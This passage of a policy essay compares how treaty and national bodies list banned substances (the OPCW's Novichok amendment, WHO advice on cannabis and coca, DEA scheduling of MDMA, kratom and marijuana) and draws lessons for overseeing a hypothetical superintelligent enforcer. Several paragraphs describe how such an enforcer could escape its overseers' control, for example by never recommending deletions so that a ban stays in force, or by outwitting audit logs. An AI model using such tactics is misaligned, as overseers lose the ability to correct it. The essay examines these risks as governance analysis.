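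Russia proposed five groups of chemicals. The first two were smaller selections from the same two families as the rival proposal, and both proposals covered the agent used in Salisbury. The third group was a single further Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, an unrelated class of poisons that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War. The Secretariat concluded that the first four groups met the criteria for Schedule 1 but the fifth did not. Russia would not withdraw the fifth, so the Council rejected the whole proposal.

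Both recommendations then drew an objection on the same day, which moved the dispute to the Conference. At the end of April, Russia offered to merge the proposals into one compromise text. The three sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group.

On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals with a single fall of the gavel. No delegation asked to speak, and the delegates applauded. Guthrie's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (CBW Events, 2019) describes the outcome as "one decision to take two decisions". This allowed Russia to have its text considered together with the joint one, while the sponsors of the joint proposal kept theirs separate. The changes entered into force on 7 June 2020, as SIPRI confirms, 600 days after the first proposal and more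 than two years after the attack.

### What the experts settled and what the states bargained over

The states accused one another of bad faith. They disagreed about how many chemicals to add besides the Salisbury agent, whether the fifth group qualified, and whether to have one text or two, but nobody argued against listing that agent. Each side had proposed chemicals from the other side's old weapons research. The carbamates may have appealed to Russia partly for that reason, although they are poisonous and the Secretariat found that they met the criteria. The name was sensitive too, and Kelle observes that the word "Novichok" appears neither in the amended schedules nor in the OPCW documents that explain them.

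The final list matches the Secretariat's evaluation, including the four groups that passed and leaving out the one that failed. This could mean that the Secretariat made the real decision and the states only formally approved it, or that informed states reached the same conclusions themselves. Britain, for one, had its own military laboratory at Porton Down and told the Council in detail why it agreed with the Secretariat about each group. The match alone therefore cannot show whether the states would have refused bad advice. Russia's objection is better evidence of independence, because it could hold up a change that the Secretariat had evaluated and the Council had endorsed. Had Russia not objected to the joint proposal, it would have become final in April.

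Britain's agreement was meaningful because Britain could check the work itself at Porton Down. No member state could check a superintelligent enforcer's work this way. The states might still argue over the wording and delay the enforcer's proposals for months, but they could not independently tell whether the fifth group belonged on the list.

The agreement also cost industry unusually little. The Dutch ambassador told the Council that the two chemical families in the joint proposal had no known permitted use. In August 2019, the United States Department of Commerce asked American companies how the two proposals would affect legitimate business, as a government would before listing anything valuable. A ban on fast folding would bring vaccine makers and hospitals into the negotiations, and it would be rash to assume that 193 states would still reach consensus within two years.

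Because the procedure was public, the delay gave laboratories fair warning, but it also let members avoid declaring facilities by dismantling them before the amendment took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks had originated. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if Russia finished the demolition by June 2020, it would never have to declare the site.

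The new entries also soon proved incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, an OPCW team found a nerve agent that resembled several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule, Kelle reports. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned a few months earlier that the amendment left gaps, because one entry covered a single chemical when it could have covered its whole family, and had recommended broader class entries. The general purpose criterion still covered the attack, but the poison was not subject to routine inspection, and an enforcer that acted only on the list would have ignored it.

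### Eighteen years over the meaning of "law enforcement"

The treaty allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but the states left the term "law enforcement" vague. Guthrie attributes such ambiguities to the compromises negotiators needed to reach consensus. They left open, for example, whether police may spray people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong opioids, to knock them out.

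The Board first addressed the science in 2003, when it thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound of this kind with a sufficient margin of safety. In 2008 it warned that drug research was producing many new compounds that act very selectively on the nervous system. States meanwhile argued about vocabulary. Switzerland spoke of "incapacitants" until Australia proposed in 2014 that everyone say "CNS-acting chemicals", because the older term was holding up the debate.

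By the November 2019 Conference, Australia, Switzerland and the United States were preparing a decision to declare the aerosol use of these chemicals inconsistent with law enforcement. The Conference adopted such a decision in December 2021, by vote rather than by consensus. The decision settled how to read a phrase that had been in the treaty since 1993, without adding anything to the schedules.

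The scientists could estimate how many people a sprayed drug might kill, but they couldn't determine what the negotiators had meant by law enforcement, or whether rescuing hostages would justify some deaths. The states had to decide those questions, and they took 18 years after the Board's first report to answer one of them. They never voted down the Board's advice, as a United Nations commission has sometimes done with expert advice on drugs, but they didn't act on it for most of that time.

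Human inspectors can leave a disputed phrase unresolved for 18 years because they seldom have to act on it. An enforcer with orders to stop every prohibited use would have to decide what to do the first time a police force prepared to spray a chemical for a disputed purpose. If the enforcer intervened, it would be banning the practice on its own interpretation, and if it held back, it would be allowing the practice. A listing body that wants to keep the power of interpretation would therefore have to tell the enforcer in advance what to do while a question is open. The simplest instruction would be to leave doubtful uses alone until the body has ruled, but that would be reckless for some poisons.

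### Letting the inspectors name the attacker

The inspecting side gained its largest new power in June 2018, during the Novichok dispute. Since 2014 an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission had investigated whether chemical weapons were used in the Syrian civil war, but it did not identify the attackers. A separate joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had concluded that government forces were responsible for some of the attacks. At a special session that June, the Conference authorised the OPCW to identify those responsible wherever the evidence allowed. The decision went to a vote because several states opposed it.

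The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began with nine incidents in Syria. According to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, the team's staff saw only the information they needed, its computers had no connection to outside networks, and its system kept an unalterable log of deletions. Precautions like these let other people check later whether the investigators tampered with evidence. A listing body would need something similar to check a machine, though this would be harder to arrange if the machine were cleverer than whoever designed the log.

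Russia called the decision illegitimate and said it infringed the rights of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Iran complained that the decision had diverted the organisation from its technical work. Both governments had an interest in the outcome, but they were right that the decision changed the inspectors' work. Identifying a poison is mostly chemistry, but naming the government that used it is an accusation that may lead other states to impose sanctions.

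Guthrie responds to the charge that the decision politicised the treaty in *The closing day of the CSP and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2019). He argues that using a banned weapon is the most political act a member can commit, and that consensus becomes impossible when one member is breaking the rules, because that member will never agree to measures against itself. The argument is hard to rebut, and it applies to any listing body that includes potential offenders. If every member had to approve a new entry or a new enforcement power, the offender could veto either.

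The states gave the inspectors this power after a public quarrel and could in principle take it back. But if consensus failed, revoking it would require another two-thirds majority, so the team's supporters could block the change with just over a third of the votes.

The opponents had a better chance with the budget, which also needs a two-thirds majority when members cannot agree. In November 2019 Russia and China objected to a draft budget that included money for the team. The Conference passed it by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. If 42 of the 125 votes cast had been against, the budget would have failed, so a minority could have cut off the team's money unless voluntary contributions replaced it. Voluntary contributions of €1.3 million had already paid for the team's needs that year.

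Inspectors may eventually need less help from the states they investigate. McLeish reports that a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board spent part of 2019 studying satellite-based and remote verification, as well as robots and artificial intelligence for investigations in dangerous places. Such tools would let a team learn more about a site without entering it, which would weaken one of the simplest controls a state has over international inspectors, refusing them entry. Syria used this control in April 2019, when its deputy foreign minister told the Director-General that his government would not give the team's coordinator a visa to visit Damascus.

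## The United Nations drug treaties and the World Health Organization's advice

Unlike the Director-General of the OPCW, who cannot propose changes to the chemical weapons schedules, the World Health Organization (WHO) can recommend changes to the United Nations' lists of controlled drugs. States vote on those lists, but under the older of the two main treaties they can make only the changes that WHO recommends. They can also reject its recommendations, as they did in December 2020 with most of its proposals on cannabis. In 2025 WHO recommended that the coca leaf stay on the list, so states had no proposed change to vote on.

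WHO advises but does not enforce. Its record is relevant because a superintelligent enforcer would know more than anyone else about the technologies it policed and would probably become the listing body's main adviser too.

### From the expert committee to the police

A government or WHO can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a list may need changing. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of outside scientists, reviews how the substance acts, how much harm it does and whether it has medical uses. WHO then sends a recommendation to the Secretary-General, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides whether to change the list. The UN Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member states.

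A separate body, the International Narcotics Control Board, monitors compliance. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), it has 13 members, who must not hold posts that would compromise their impartiality. The Board examines each country's estimate of the drugs it needs for medicine and research, and makes the estimate itself if the government sends none. States pass the criminal laws and make the arrests, and the Board has no police force.

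WHO's choice of what to review matters because there are so many candidates. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances by March 2026, according to its *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026). UNODC has announced that the expert committee's next meeting, due on 19 to 22 October 2026, will consider seven substances and give only five a full review. WHO has therefore decided, with the help of UNODC's data, that hundreds of other substances can wait, long before any state votes.

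### How far WHO's findings bind the states

The 1961 convention covers cannabis, coca and the opioids. The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1976), concluded in 1971, extended control to many synthetic drugs. The two treaties give WHO's advice different weight.

Under the 1961 convention, once WHO has made the necessary findings, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs "may, in accordance with the recommendation of the World Health Organization", change a schedule. The word "may" allows the Commission's member states to refuse the recommended change, but the rest of the phrase stops them from substituting their own. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reads the treaty the same way.

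The 1971 convention makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" but also directs the Commission to consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The Commission can accept a recommendation, reject it, or control the drug under a different schedule, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *International Drug Scheduling* (2026).

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
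|---|---|---|
| Choices open to the Commission | Accept WHO's recommendation or refuse it | Accept, refuse, or choose another schedule |
| Majority | More than half of the members voting, ignoring abstentions | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 votes |
| Temporary controls before a decision | The Commission may order them | Each state considers whether to apply them |
| Entry into force | When a state receives notice | 180 days after notice, with a partial opt-out for new listings |
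| Deadline for asking the Economic and Social Council to review a change | 90 days | 180 days |

The 1961 convention has a form of emergency listing, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lacks. The states hold this power and can impose temporary controls before WHO has finished its assessment, but they cannot lift controls temporarily.

The 1971 wording resembles the arrangement many defenders of a human listing body would want, in which the expert settles the facts and the political body decides what to do about them. This requires someone to decide which questions are scientific. If an enforcer could present almost any question as scientific, the delegates would have very little left to decide.

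Some governments also commit their votes before the session. American law requires the US delegate to follow the health secretary's recommendation on proposals under the 1971 convention, but not the 1961 convention. The European Union has no vote, but 14 of its members had one in March 2026, and under EU law they are expected to follow a joint position. The European Commission proposed that they support all three of WHO's recommended additions at that session because these matched current scientific knowledge. If this was deference to WHO, it took place in Brussels before the Commission on Narcotic Drugs met in Vienna.

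### The cannabis votes of December 2020

WHO submitted eight recommendations on cannabis in January 2019. Cannabis and its resin were then in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). Schedule IV is for drugs that WHO finds especially liable to abuse, with no offsetting medical advantages. A state may ban these drugs, except for small amounts for research, if it considers a ban necessary.

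In its March 2020 decision *Changes in the scope of control of substances*, the Commission postponed the vote until December so that members could clarify what the recommendations would do and why WHO had made them (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2020). Its members then planned three two-day meetings to work through the recommendations, according to CND Blog's *CND second intersessional meeting* (2020).

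The recommendations came to the vote as six numbered proposals.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1: remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV, keeping them in Schedule I | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| 5.2: move dronabinol, a form of THC, from the 1971 convention to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| 5.3 and 5.6: changes that depended on 5.2 | – | – | – | No vote |
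| 5.4: delete "extracts and tinctures of cannabis" from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| 5.5: clarify the status of cannabidiol (CBD) preparations with traces of THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

The Commission narrowly adopted the first proposal. If one state had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied at 26 each, and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV. Under the 1971 convention's rule, the proposal would have fallen nine votes short.

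Russia had organised a bloc that included 15 voting members and opposed any change to the schedules, the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), an advocacy group, reported at the time. A state can hold that position without taking a view on the evidence about cannabis. The United States supported the first proposal and argued that it could stimulate research into the drug's medical potential and its effects on public health, as quoted in Marijuana Moment's *United Nations removes marijuana from most strict global drug category* (2020).

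Many states outside Russia's bloc also opposed the CBD proposal. Only six states supported it, so at least 17 of the 27 that had voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV must have voted against the CBD proposal. Cannabis Law Report's *And the result of the vote?* (2020), which regretted the result, blames ambiguous drafting and says WHO's answers to states' questions added to the confusion. The proposal on extracts and tinctures also failed, although WHO had explained that it would only remove a duplicate entry and not relax any controls. In the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2020) roll call, the United States, Germany and Mexico voted for it, while China, India and Brazil were among those against.

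States don't automatically approve what WHO recommends. But most of the proposals they rejected were about how to arrange the lists, such as which treaty should cover THC, and diplomats could judge that about as well as pharmacologists. The first proposal, which passed, depended much more on medical evidence. Every rejection also left existing controls in place, so a state with doubts could see "no" as the cautious vote. Rejecting a new ban feels riskier, especially if the adviser has just described how many people might die without it.

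### Coca leaf and the vote that never happened

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years. WHO's experts concluded in the early 1950s that the habit was a form of addiction, and the 1961 convention put the leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine. In 2023 WHO agreed to review the leaf's status after Bolivia requested it with Colombia's support. WHO could recommend leaving the leaf in Schedule I, moving it to the slightly less strict Schedule II, or removing it from the schedules.

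Four teams of academics spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature on coca leaf for WHO. They found no evidence of clinically meaningful harm to public health, according to *Coca review denouement*, a critique by Martin Jelsma and John Walsh published by WOLA and the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group. In October 2025, the committee, made up of 14 other experts, met and recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I.

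Their main reason was that cocaine is easy to make from coca leaf. The 1961 convention allows states to list a substance that is "convertible" into a listed drug. WHO's guidance defines a convertible substance as one that a clandestine manufacturer could practicably and profitably transform into a controlled drug. The recommendation, which the FDA reproduces, estimates that a tonne of fresh leaves can be made into about 1.4 kilograms of cocaine base without special expertise or equipment. It also estimates that a hectare of coca produces enough leaf for about 5 kilograms of cocaine a year.

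The committee also thought that loosening controls on the leaf could pose an especially serious risk to public health because cocaine production had risen by 34 per cent in 2023. It accepted that traditional chewing and coca tea did not appear to be particularly dangerous, though the long-term evidence was thin. In one study of more than 1,300 people who had chewed coca, 2.3 per cent met the criterion for dependence. The committee noted that some countries already exempt traditional use.

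When the Commission met in March 2026, the chair announced that there was "no scheduling action foreseen" on coca, according to an unofficial United Nations (2026) transcript. WHO (2026) explains that no vote was needed because WHO had proposed no change, yet it also states that the Commission "confirmed" WHO's conclusion. Ghana's delegate likewise described the outcome as affirming an international consensus, although nobody had counted the states that agreed.

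Even if all 53 members had wanted to take coca off the list, they could not have done so at that session. They also could not have appealed, because the Economic and Social Council reviews only decisions that change a schedule. A state could request another review, but the request would go back to WHO, which had last considered the leaf in 1992. The only other option was to amend the treaty.

This is *agenda power*, control over which proposals reach the body that decides. WHO did not have to persuade any delegates. A vote might well have kept coca on the list anyway, since the United States, France and Peru had all spoken against removing it. But a defeat for Bolivia would at least have shown that the states themselves wanted to keep the ban.

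The 1971 convention might have allowed a vote. It lets the Commission transfer or delete a substance already on its lists after "taking into account" WHO's communication, and does not require the change to match a WHO recommendation. A state could argue that this lets the Commission delete a substance against WHO's advice, though the deletion would need 36 votes.

A body that lists technologies could lose the power to lift a ban in the same way. Suppose a cheap antidote appears for the fast-folding poisons and every state wants to legalise the technique. If the rules allow only deletions that the enforcer recommends, the enforcer can keep the ban for ever, without disobeying anyone, by finding after each review that nothing has changed. The power to delete entries, one of the main reasons for having a listing body, would then be of little use.

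### Was WHO right about coca?

Jelsma and Walsh argue that WHO misread the word "convertible", which in their view refers to precursors, whose molecules a manufacturer alters to make a drug. WHO's own background review explained that cocaine is already present in the leaf and that a solvent only separates it out. They add that WHO had never relied on ease of extraction to recommend listing any other plant, including cannabis and khat. In a statement to the Commission, also titled *Coca review denouement* (2026), TNI warns that the reasoning could set a precedent for other plants.

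They also object to how WHO chose the committee. Its secretariat excluded anyone from the Andean region or with expertise on coca, on the grounds that they might have preconceived opinions. Observers from UNODC and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, attended as usual. When states later asked whether the committee had taken legal advice, WHO replied that its own legal department and these observers had provided it. The Board had therefore helped to interpret the test for keeping a substance on the list.

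The critics point out that separate articles of the 1961 convention control coca growing, and argue that these would still apply if the leaf were removed from the schedules. They also dismiss the fear that traffickers would extract cocaine from legal coca products. They calculate that making one kilogram of cocaine would take about 700,000 Colombian coca tea bags, costing almost $90,000, while a kilogram sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

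WHO can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Under its guidance, it considers what a clandestine manufacturer can do profitably, and it makes no difference to a trafficker whether the process changes a molecule or only extracts it. The expert committee of 1992 had also cited the ease of extracting cocaine, so WHO did not invent the argument to avoid a difficult vote. The tea-bag calculation shows that retail packets are a poor source of cocaine, but it doesn't cover bulk leaf near the farms, where Jelsma and Walsh accept that extraction is practical. For bulk leaf, their case depends on the remaining controls on growers, which WHO had some reason to doubt because coca growing and cocaine production were both increasing under the existing rules.

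An unexpected argument in WHO's favour comes from ENCOD, a European coalition that campaigns for drug policy reform. Its *Oral and written statement submitted to 48th ECDD* (2025) argues that effective removal of coca from Schedule I is legally impossible without amending the treaty. If so, a recommendation to remove coca would have achieved less than Bolivia hoped, although the states could still have debated the recommendation.

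WHO's reading of "convertible" is defensible, but applying it to coca after ignoring it for other plants is hard to justify. The complaint about procedure is stronger. WHO declined to consider Indigenous rights because they fell outside the committee's mandate, and a medical committee should probably be cautious about ruling on them. States could have weighed those rights against the risk of more cocaine, but they never formally did because WHO's recommendation ended the matter.

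### Drugs that states cannot add by themselves

The same rule keeps substances off the list. At the March 2026 session, Nigeria asked for international controls on tramadol, an opioid painkiller that traffickers sell in West Africa in doses far above medical limits. Kenya urged WHO to evaluate tramadol and to continue discussing ketamine. Without WHO's agreement, the Commission could order only temporary controls under the 1961 convention, and only after a formal notification.

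Jelsma and Walsh praise the expert committee for resisting political pressure and preventing the possible listing of ketamine and kratom, a plant with psychoactive leaves, but they believe it gave in to such pressure on coca. Both results depended on WHO's power to withhold a recommendation. If a listing body wants an adviser with this power to protect it from hasty bans, it has to accept that the adviser will sometimes block a ban that most of the body's members want.

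The Commission has begun a wider review of the drug control system. In March 2025 it adopted resolution 68/6, which created a panel of 19 independent experts to recommend how states could implement the treaties better. The Commission chose ten of the experts, the Secretary-General five, the International Narcotics Control Board three and WHO one. TNI wants the panel to examine the scheduling procedure. The panel has yet to report, and its recommendations are meant to contribute to a review in 2029 (UNODC, 2025).

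The panel may not have the means to investigate much. The Commission's secretariat estimated the full cost at about $900,000, but by March 2026 donors had pledged only about $486,000. That was enough for two meetings of up to three days, without interpreters. According to the International Drug Policy Consortium's report *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), every statement about the panel at the session was positive, but delegations also raised questions likely to divide them, such as whether the experts can act independently.

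### What agreement with WHO can show

There seems to be no published count of how often the Commission has followed WHO since 1961. In the two rounds of voting described here, it accepted one of the four proposals it voted on in December 2020 and all three in March 2026. The 2026 proposals covered two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid, MDMB-FUBINACA. The first passed by 48 votes to none with one abstention, and the other two by 49 to none.

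The unanimous votes could look like rubber-stamping. The public had little time to find mistakes in the advice, at least in the United States, where the FDA published it on 27 February and closed comments on 5 March, four days before the session. The cases were also easy, because all three drugs were linked to deaths and had no known medical use. A well-informed delegate with no respect for WHO would probably have voted for controls anyway.

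The American votes suggest that agreement had more to do with the drugs than with loyalty to WHO. According to IDPC, the United States forced votes on every resolution at the Commission in 2025, partly because of references to WHO. A year later it voted for all three of WHO's recommendations. Members weren't simply agreeing out of habit either, since all the other resolutions in 2026 also went to a vote, and at least one state opposed the main one.

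The votes might have looked much the same if WHO's recommendations had been wrong, though that would be less likely for a drug that many governments had studied themselves. China told the Commission that it already controlled both families of drugs by class, and American police had first seized MDMB-FUBINACA in 2017, nine years before the UN listed it. The delay was bad for public health, but it gave national laboratories years to form their own opinion, as Britain's did about the Novichok agents.

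Even a complete count would leave out the recommendations that WHO never made. An adviser that expects to lose a vote can avoid proposing the change, which raises its success rate even if the states do not defer to it. Jelsma and Walsh believe something like this happened with coca, because deletion would have caused a political fight that many governments and officials in Vienna wanted to avoid. If they are right, the states influenced WHO before it advised them. But Jelsma and Walsh infer this from public statements by a few governments and from committee reasoning that they consider weak. The committee may simply have thought that coca leaf belonged on the list.

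## The United States drug schedules, where the enforcer also lists

In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency within the Justice Department, raids drug laboratories and also decides, in most cases, which drugs are illegal. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, it can add a drug to the federal schedules, move it between them or remove it. The health department has a say in most of these decisions and can sometimes stop them.

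### What the health department can settle

Congress did not intend to leave the scientific questions to law enforcement. The Nixon administration's first draft of the act gave the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, sole power to schedule drugs. The Senate's version required him only to ask the health secretary for advice. Doctors and researchers objected that most of the judgments were medical, and the House of Representatives strengthened the health secretary's role before the bill became law.

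The act, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, still gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the DEA. The agency can start proceedings on its own initiative, at the health secretary's request, or in response to a petition from any interested party.

Before proposing to add a drug to the schedules or remove one, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. Both agencies consider eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacology, the state of scientific knowledge, the history of its abuse, the scale of that abuse, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether the substance is an ingredient of a drug already on the list. To put a drug in Schedule I, the strictest of five, the DEA must find that it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted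 safety even under medical supervision. One of the DEA's own administrative law judges holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the head of the DEA decides.

The health department's recommendations are "binding" on scientific and medical matters, and the DEA may not control a drug if the department recommends against it. The department can therefore veto a new ban, but it generally cannot force the DEA to impose one. The exception is a newly approved medicine, which the DEA has 90 days to schedule if the department recommends it.

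The two agencies disagree about how far the health findings bind the DEA. In two 2021 decisions, the DEA claimed that the findings bound it on only three of the eight factors, the ones concerned with abuse. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected this view in *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) and held that the findings are binding on the science in all eight.

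### Thirty days' notice and no health veto

The ordinary procedure can take years, so in 1984 Congress added a faster one. If the DEA finds that a substance is an imminent hazard to public safety, it can publish a notice and put the substance in Schedule I 30 days later. It has to consider only the history of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. The DEA must take into account any comments from the health department but need not follow them.

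An emergency listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one more if ordinary proceedings are under way. Before 2012, both limits were half as long. The act bars courts from reviewing the order. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge an emergency listing in a criminal trial, but contesting it that way means risking prison.

The DEA used this power in September 2002 against TFMPP, a synthetic drug sold as a legal alternative to ecstasy. It concluded that TFMPP had a high potential for abuse and no medical use. When the order was about to expire in March 2004, the health department recommended against permanent control, and TFMPP came off the schedules (Marks, 2025, *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*). People had faced criminal penalties over the drug for about 18 months.

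Under these rules, a ban on fast folding could begin a month after the first notice, compared with most of a year under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The listing body would not vote until the order was about to expire.

### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

A chemist can get around a list of named drugs by altering a molecule slightly. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat some unlisted substances as if they were in Schedule I. They must show that the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. They must also show that its effect is substantially similar or stronger, or that the defendant claimed or intended that it would be. The act applies only to substances meant for human consumption.

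Prosecutors and juries decide whether an unlisted molecule is similar enough to a listed drug to be treated like one. Prosecutors choose which molecules to bring to court, and chemists have no agreed way to measure similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET, partly because experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to a listed drug's. A jury's verdict applies only to the case it heard, so another jury can reach the opposite conclusion about the same molecule.

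The company with the two-day folding kit would also be unable to find out whether its product was legal until somebody prosecuted it. A jury would at least decide the case before any punishment. If a superintelligent enforcer disabled the kits as soon as it judged them similar to a listed technology, a jury could review that decision only afterward.

A class entry can make the question much easier to answer. In February 2018 the DEA placed a family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, under emergency control. That order could have lasted only three years, so Congress repeatedly extended the controls, and in July 2025 the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made them permanent. The entry defines the family by listing changes to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with another of a specified type. It excludes substances that the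 DEA has scheduled individually and those named in another schedule.

A laboratory can check whether a molecule fits this description without estimating how similar it is to fentanyl. A precise class entry therefore leaves less to the enforcer's judgment than the Analogue Act does, even though it covers molecules nobody has made. But it also covers untested molecules, some of which may be harmless or useful as medicines.

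| Route to a ban | Who decides | Role of the health department | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | The DEA, after a hearing | Binding scientific findings and a veto | Until somebody changes it |
| Emergency listing | The DEA, after 30 days' notice | Comments that the DEA must consider | Two years, or three with an extension |
| Analogue Act | A court, in each prosecution | None required | That case only |
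| Act of Congress | Congress | None required | Until somebody changes it |

### MDMA and the copied evaluation

In 1984 the DEA recommended putting MDMA, the drug known as ecstasy, in Schedule I. Several doctors and researchers objected that it had medical uses. In 1986 the administrative law judge who heard the evidence agreed with them, found that MDMA met none of the three tests for Schedule I, and recommended Schedule III. The head of the DEA rejected the recommendation and put MDMA in Schedule I.

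The health department should have been an independent check, but it ran no tests and did not consult the FDA's panel of experts on drug abuse. The FDA, part of the department, had received a letter from government drug researchers that contradicted some of the DEA's conclusions, but did not pass it on to the official who signed the department's recommendation. According to Marks, a federal appeals court found in 1987 that the department had "simply rubber-stamped" the DEA's analysis. The court still treated this as a harmless error, because the DEA had met its legal duty to ask for an evaluation.

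The same court ruled that the DEA had misread two of the tests for Schedule I and sent the case back. In February 1988 the DEA again put MDMA in Schedule I.

In this case, the department serving as expert adviser had a veto and its own scientists, but it accepted the enforcer's analysis without doing its own.

Research on MDMA then stopped for about 20 years. Schedule I makes research slow and expensive, yet a drug needs a great deal of research before it can leave Schedule I. The ban therefore made it harder to find out whether it was a mistake. The DEA may still have been right that the medical case was weak. In 2024 the FDA rejected a company's application to approve MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another large trial.

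### Kratom and the limits of an emergency

On 31 August 2016 the DEA announced that it would use its emergency power against the two best-known active ingredients of kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that many Americans were taking as a substitute for opioids. Its notice cited nine deaths in Sweden involving krypton, a mixture of kratom and another opioid. All nine people had at least two other drugs in their blood. The notice also cited calls to US poison centres, which received 263 calls about kratom in 2015, compared with 9,104 about swallowed batteries.

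After the DEA gave notice of an emergency listing for kratom, users protested and members of Congress asked the agency to reconsider. In October 2016 the DEA withdrew the notice, before any listing had taken effect, and invited public comments. The health department had no veto at that stage, and it then supported the listing. The 30-day notice period gave the protesters time to object before a ban could take effect.

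The health department reversed its position in 2018, when an assistant secretary blocked the listing of kratom even though the FDA wanted it. He argued that a ban could leave some users in severe pain and push others towards heroin or fentanyl, and that it would make research on the drug harder. Marks uses this case to argue that health officials should consider the harm from a ban as well as the harm from the drug. That is a reasonable reading of "risk to the public health", and a police agency is badly placed to make the judgment because it mostly meets people a drug has harmed.

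Ten years after its first notice, the DEA returned to kratom with a narrower target. On 26 August 2026 it placed three strong opioids related to the plant under emergency control. According to a Justice Department statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* (2026), it then planned a new notice for a fourth compound, 7-OH, one of its two targets in 2016. The health department had recommended thresholds to separate concentrated products from ordinary kratom, such as a limit of one milligram per gram in solid products. The DEA adopted them in its proposal, although the emergency procedure didn't require it to. The delay since 2016 can't fully explain the narrower approach, because the concentrated products are partly a different problem from the leaf.

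### Marijuana and two presidents who wanted the same change

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and reformers soon petitioned to move it to Schedule V, the least strict. The government refused, and over the next two decades a federal appeals court sent the petition back four times. By 1989 the DEA was using an eight-part test for whether a drug had a "currently accepted medical use". The court ruled in 1991 that a Schedule I drug could not logically satisfy three of the parts. One of them required the drug to be generally available, which the ban prevented.

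The DEA replaced this with a five-part test modelled on the requirements for approving new medicines. The court accepted the test in 1994, and the agency used it to turn down petitions for more than 20 years. The enforcer thus defined "currently accepted medical use", a phrase Congress had written into the law. Courts largely deferred to the agency's definitions under a doctrine that the Supreme Court overturned in 2024, so judges may now be less willing to accept them.

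In October 2022 President Biden asked both departments to review marijuana. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, using a new test. It asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug's medical use under state programmes, and whether credible science supported at least one of those uses. More than 30,000 practitioners in 43 states and other jurisdictions had authority to recommend marijuana. The DEA told Congress that it kept "the final authority" whatever the health department said, according to Marijuana Moment's *DEA Tells Congress It Has ‘Final Authority’ On Marijuana*.

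In its opinion of 11 April 2024, the Office of Legal Counsel found the DEA's five-part test for accepted medical use too narrow and the health department's test sufficient. But it concluded that the department's overall finding of an accepted medical use does not bind the DEA, because that finding involves more than science. The department's underlying scientific findings do bind the DEA, but only until it formally proposes a rule. After that, the DEA must give them "significant deference" and may not redo the assessment from scratch.

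The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) says the dispute was resolved in favour of the DEA, while the blog post *reading tea leaves on marijuana* (2024) says the opinion favoured the health department. The first description fits the outcome on how long the findings bind, and the second fits the outcome on the definition of medical use.

Marks argues that the health department's findings should bind the DEA throughout, since Congress set no time limit. The Office of Legal Counsel called the question close, but reasoned that a formal hearing would make little sense if the DEA had to ignore scientific evidence presented there. This is a fair point, but it means the health department's authority weakens just as the DEA approaches its decision. The Office of Legal Counsel is also part of the Justice Department, like the DEA, although it did reject the DEA's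 main test.

In May 2024 the Attorney General himself signed the proposal to move marijuana to Schedule III, a step he normally leaves to the head of the DEA. He could do this because the Controlled Substances Act gives the scheduling power to him, and he delegates it to the DEA. A listing body that delegates work to an enforcer would want to keep the right to do that work itself.

The proposal still had to go through a DEA hearing. The first proceedings stalled in January 2025 after the judge retired. President Trump ordered the government to pursue the same change in December 2025. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana in FDA-approved products or under a state medical licence to Schedule III. It then restarted the hearing for all other marijuana, and the DEA now argued for the change.

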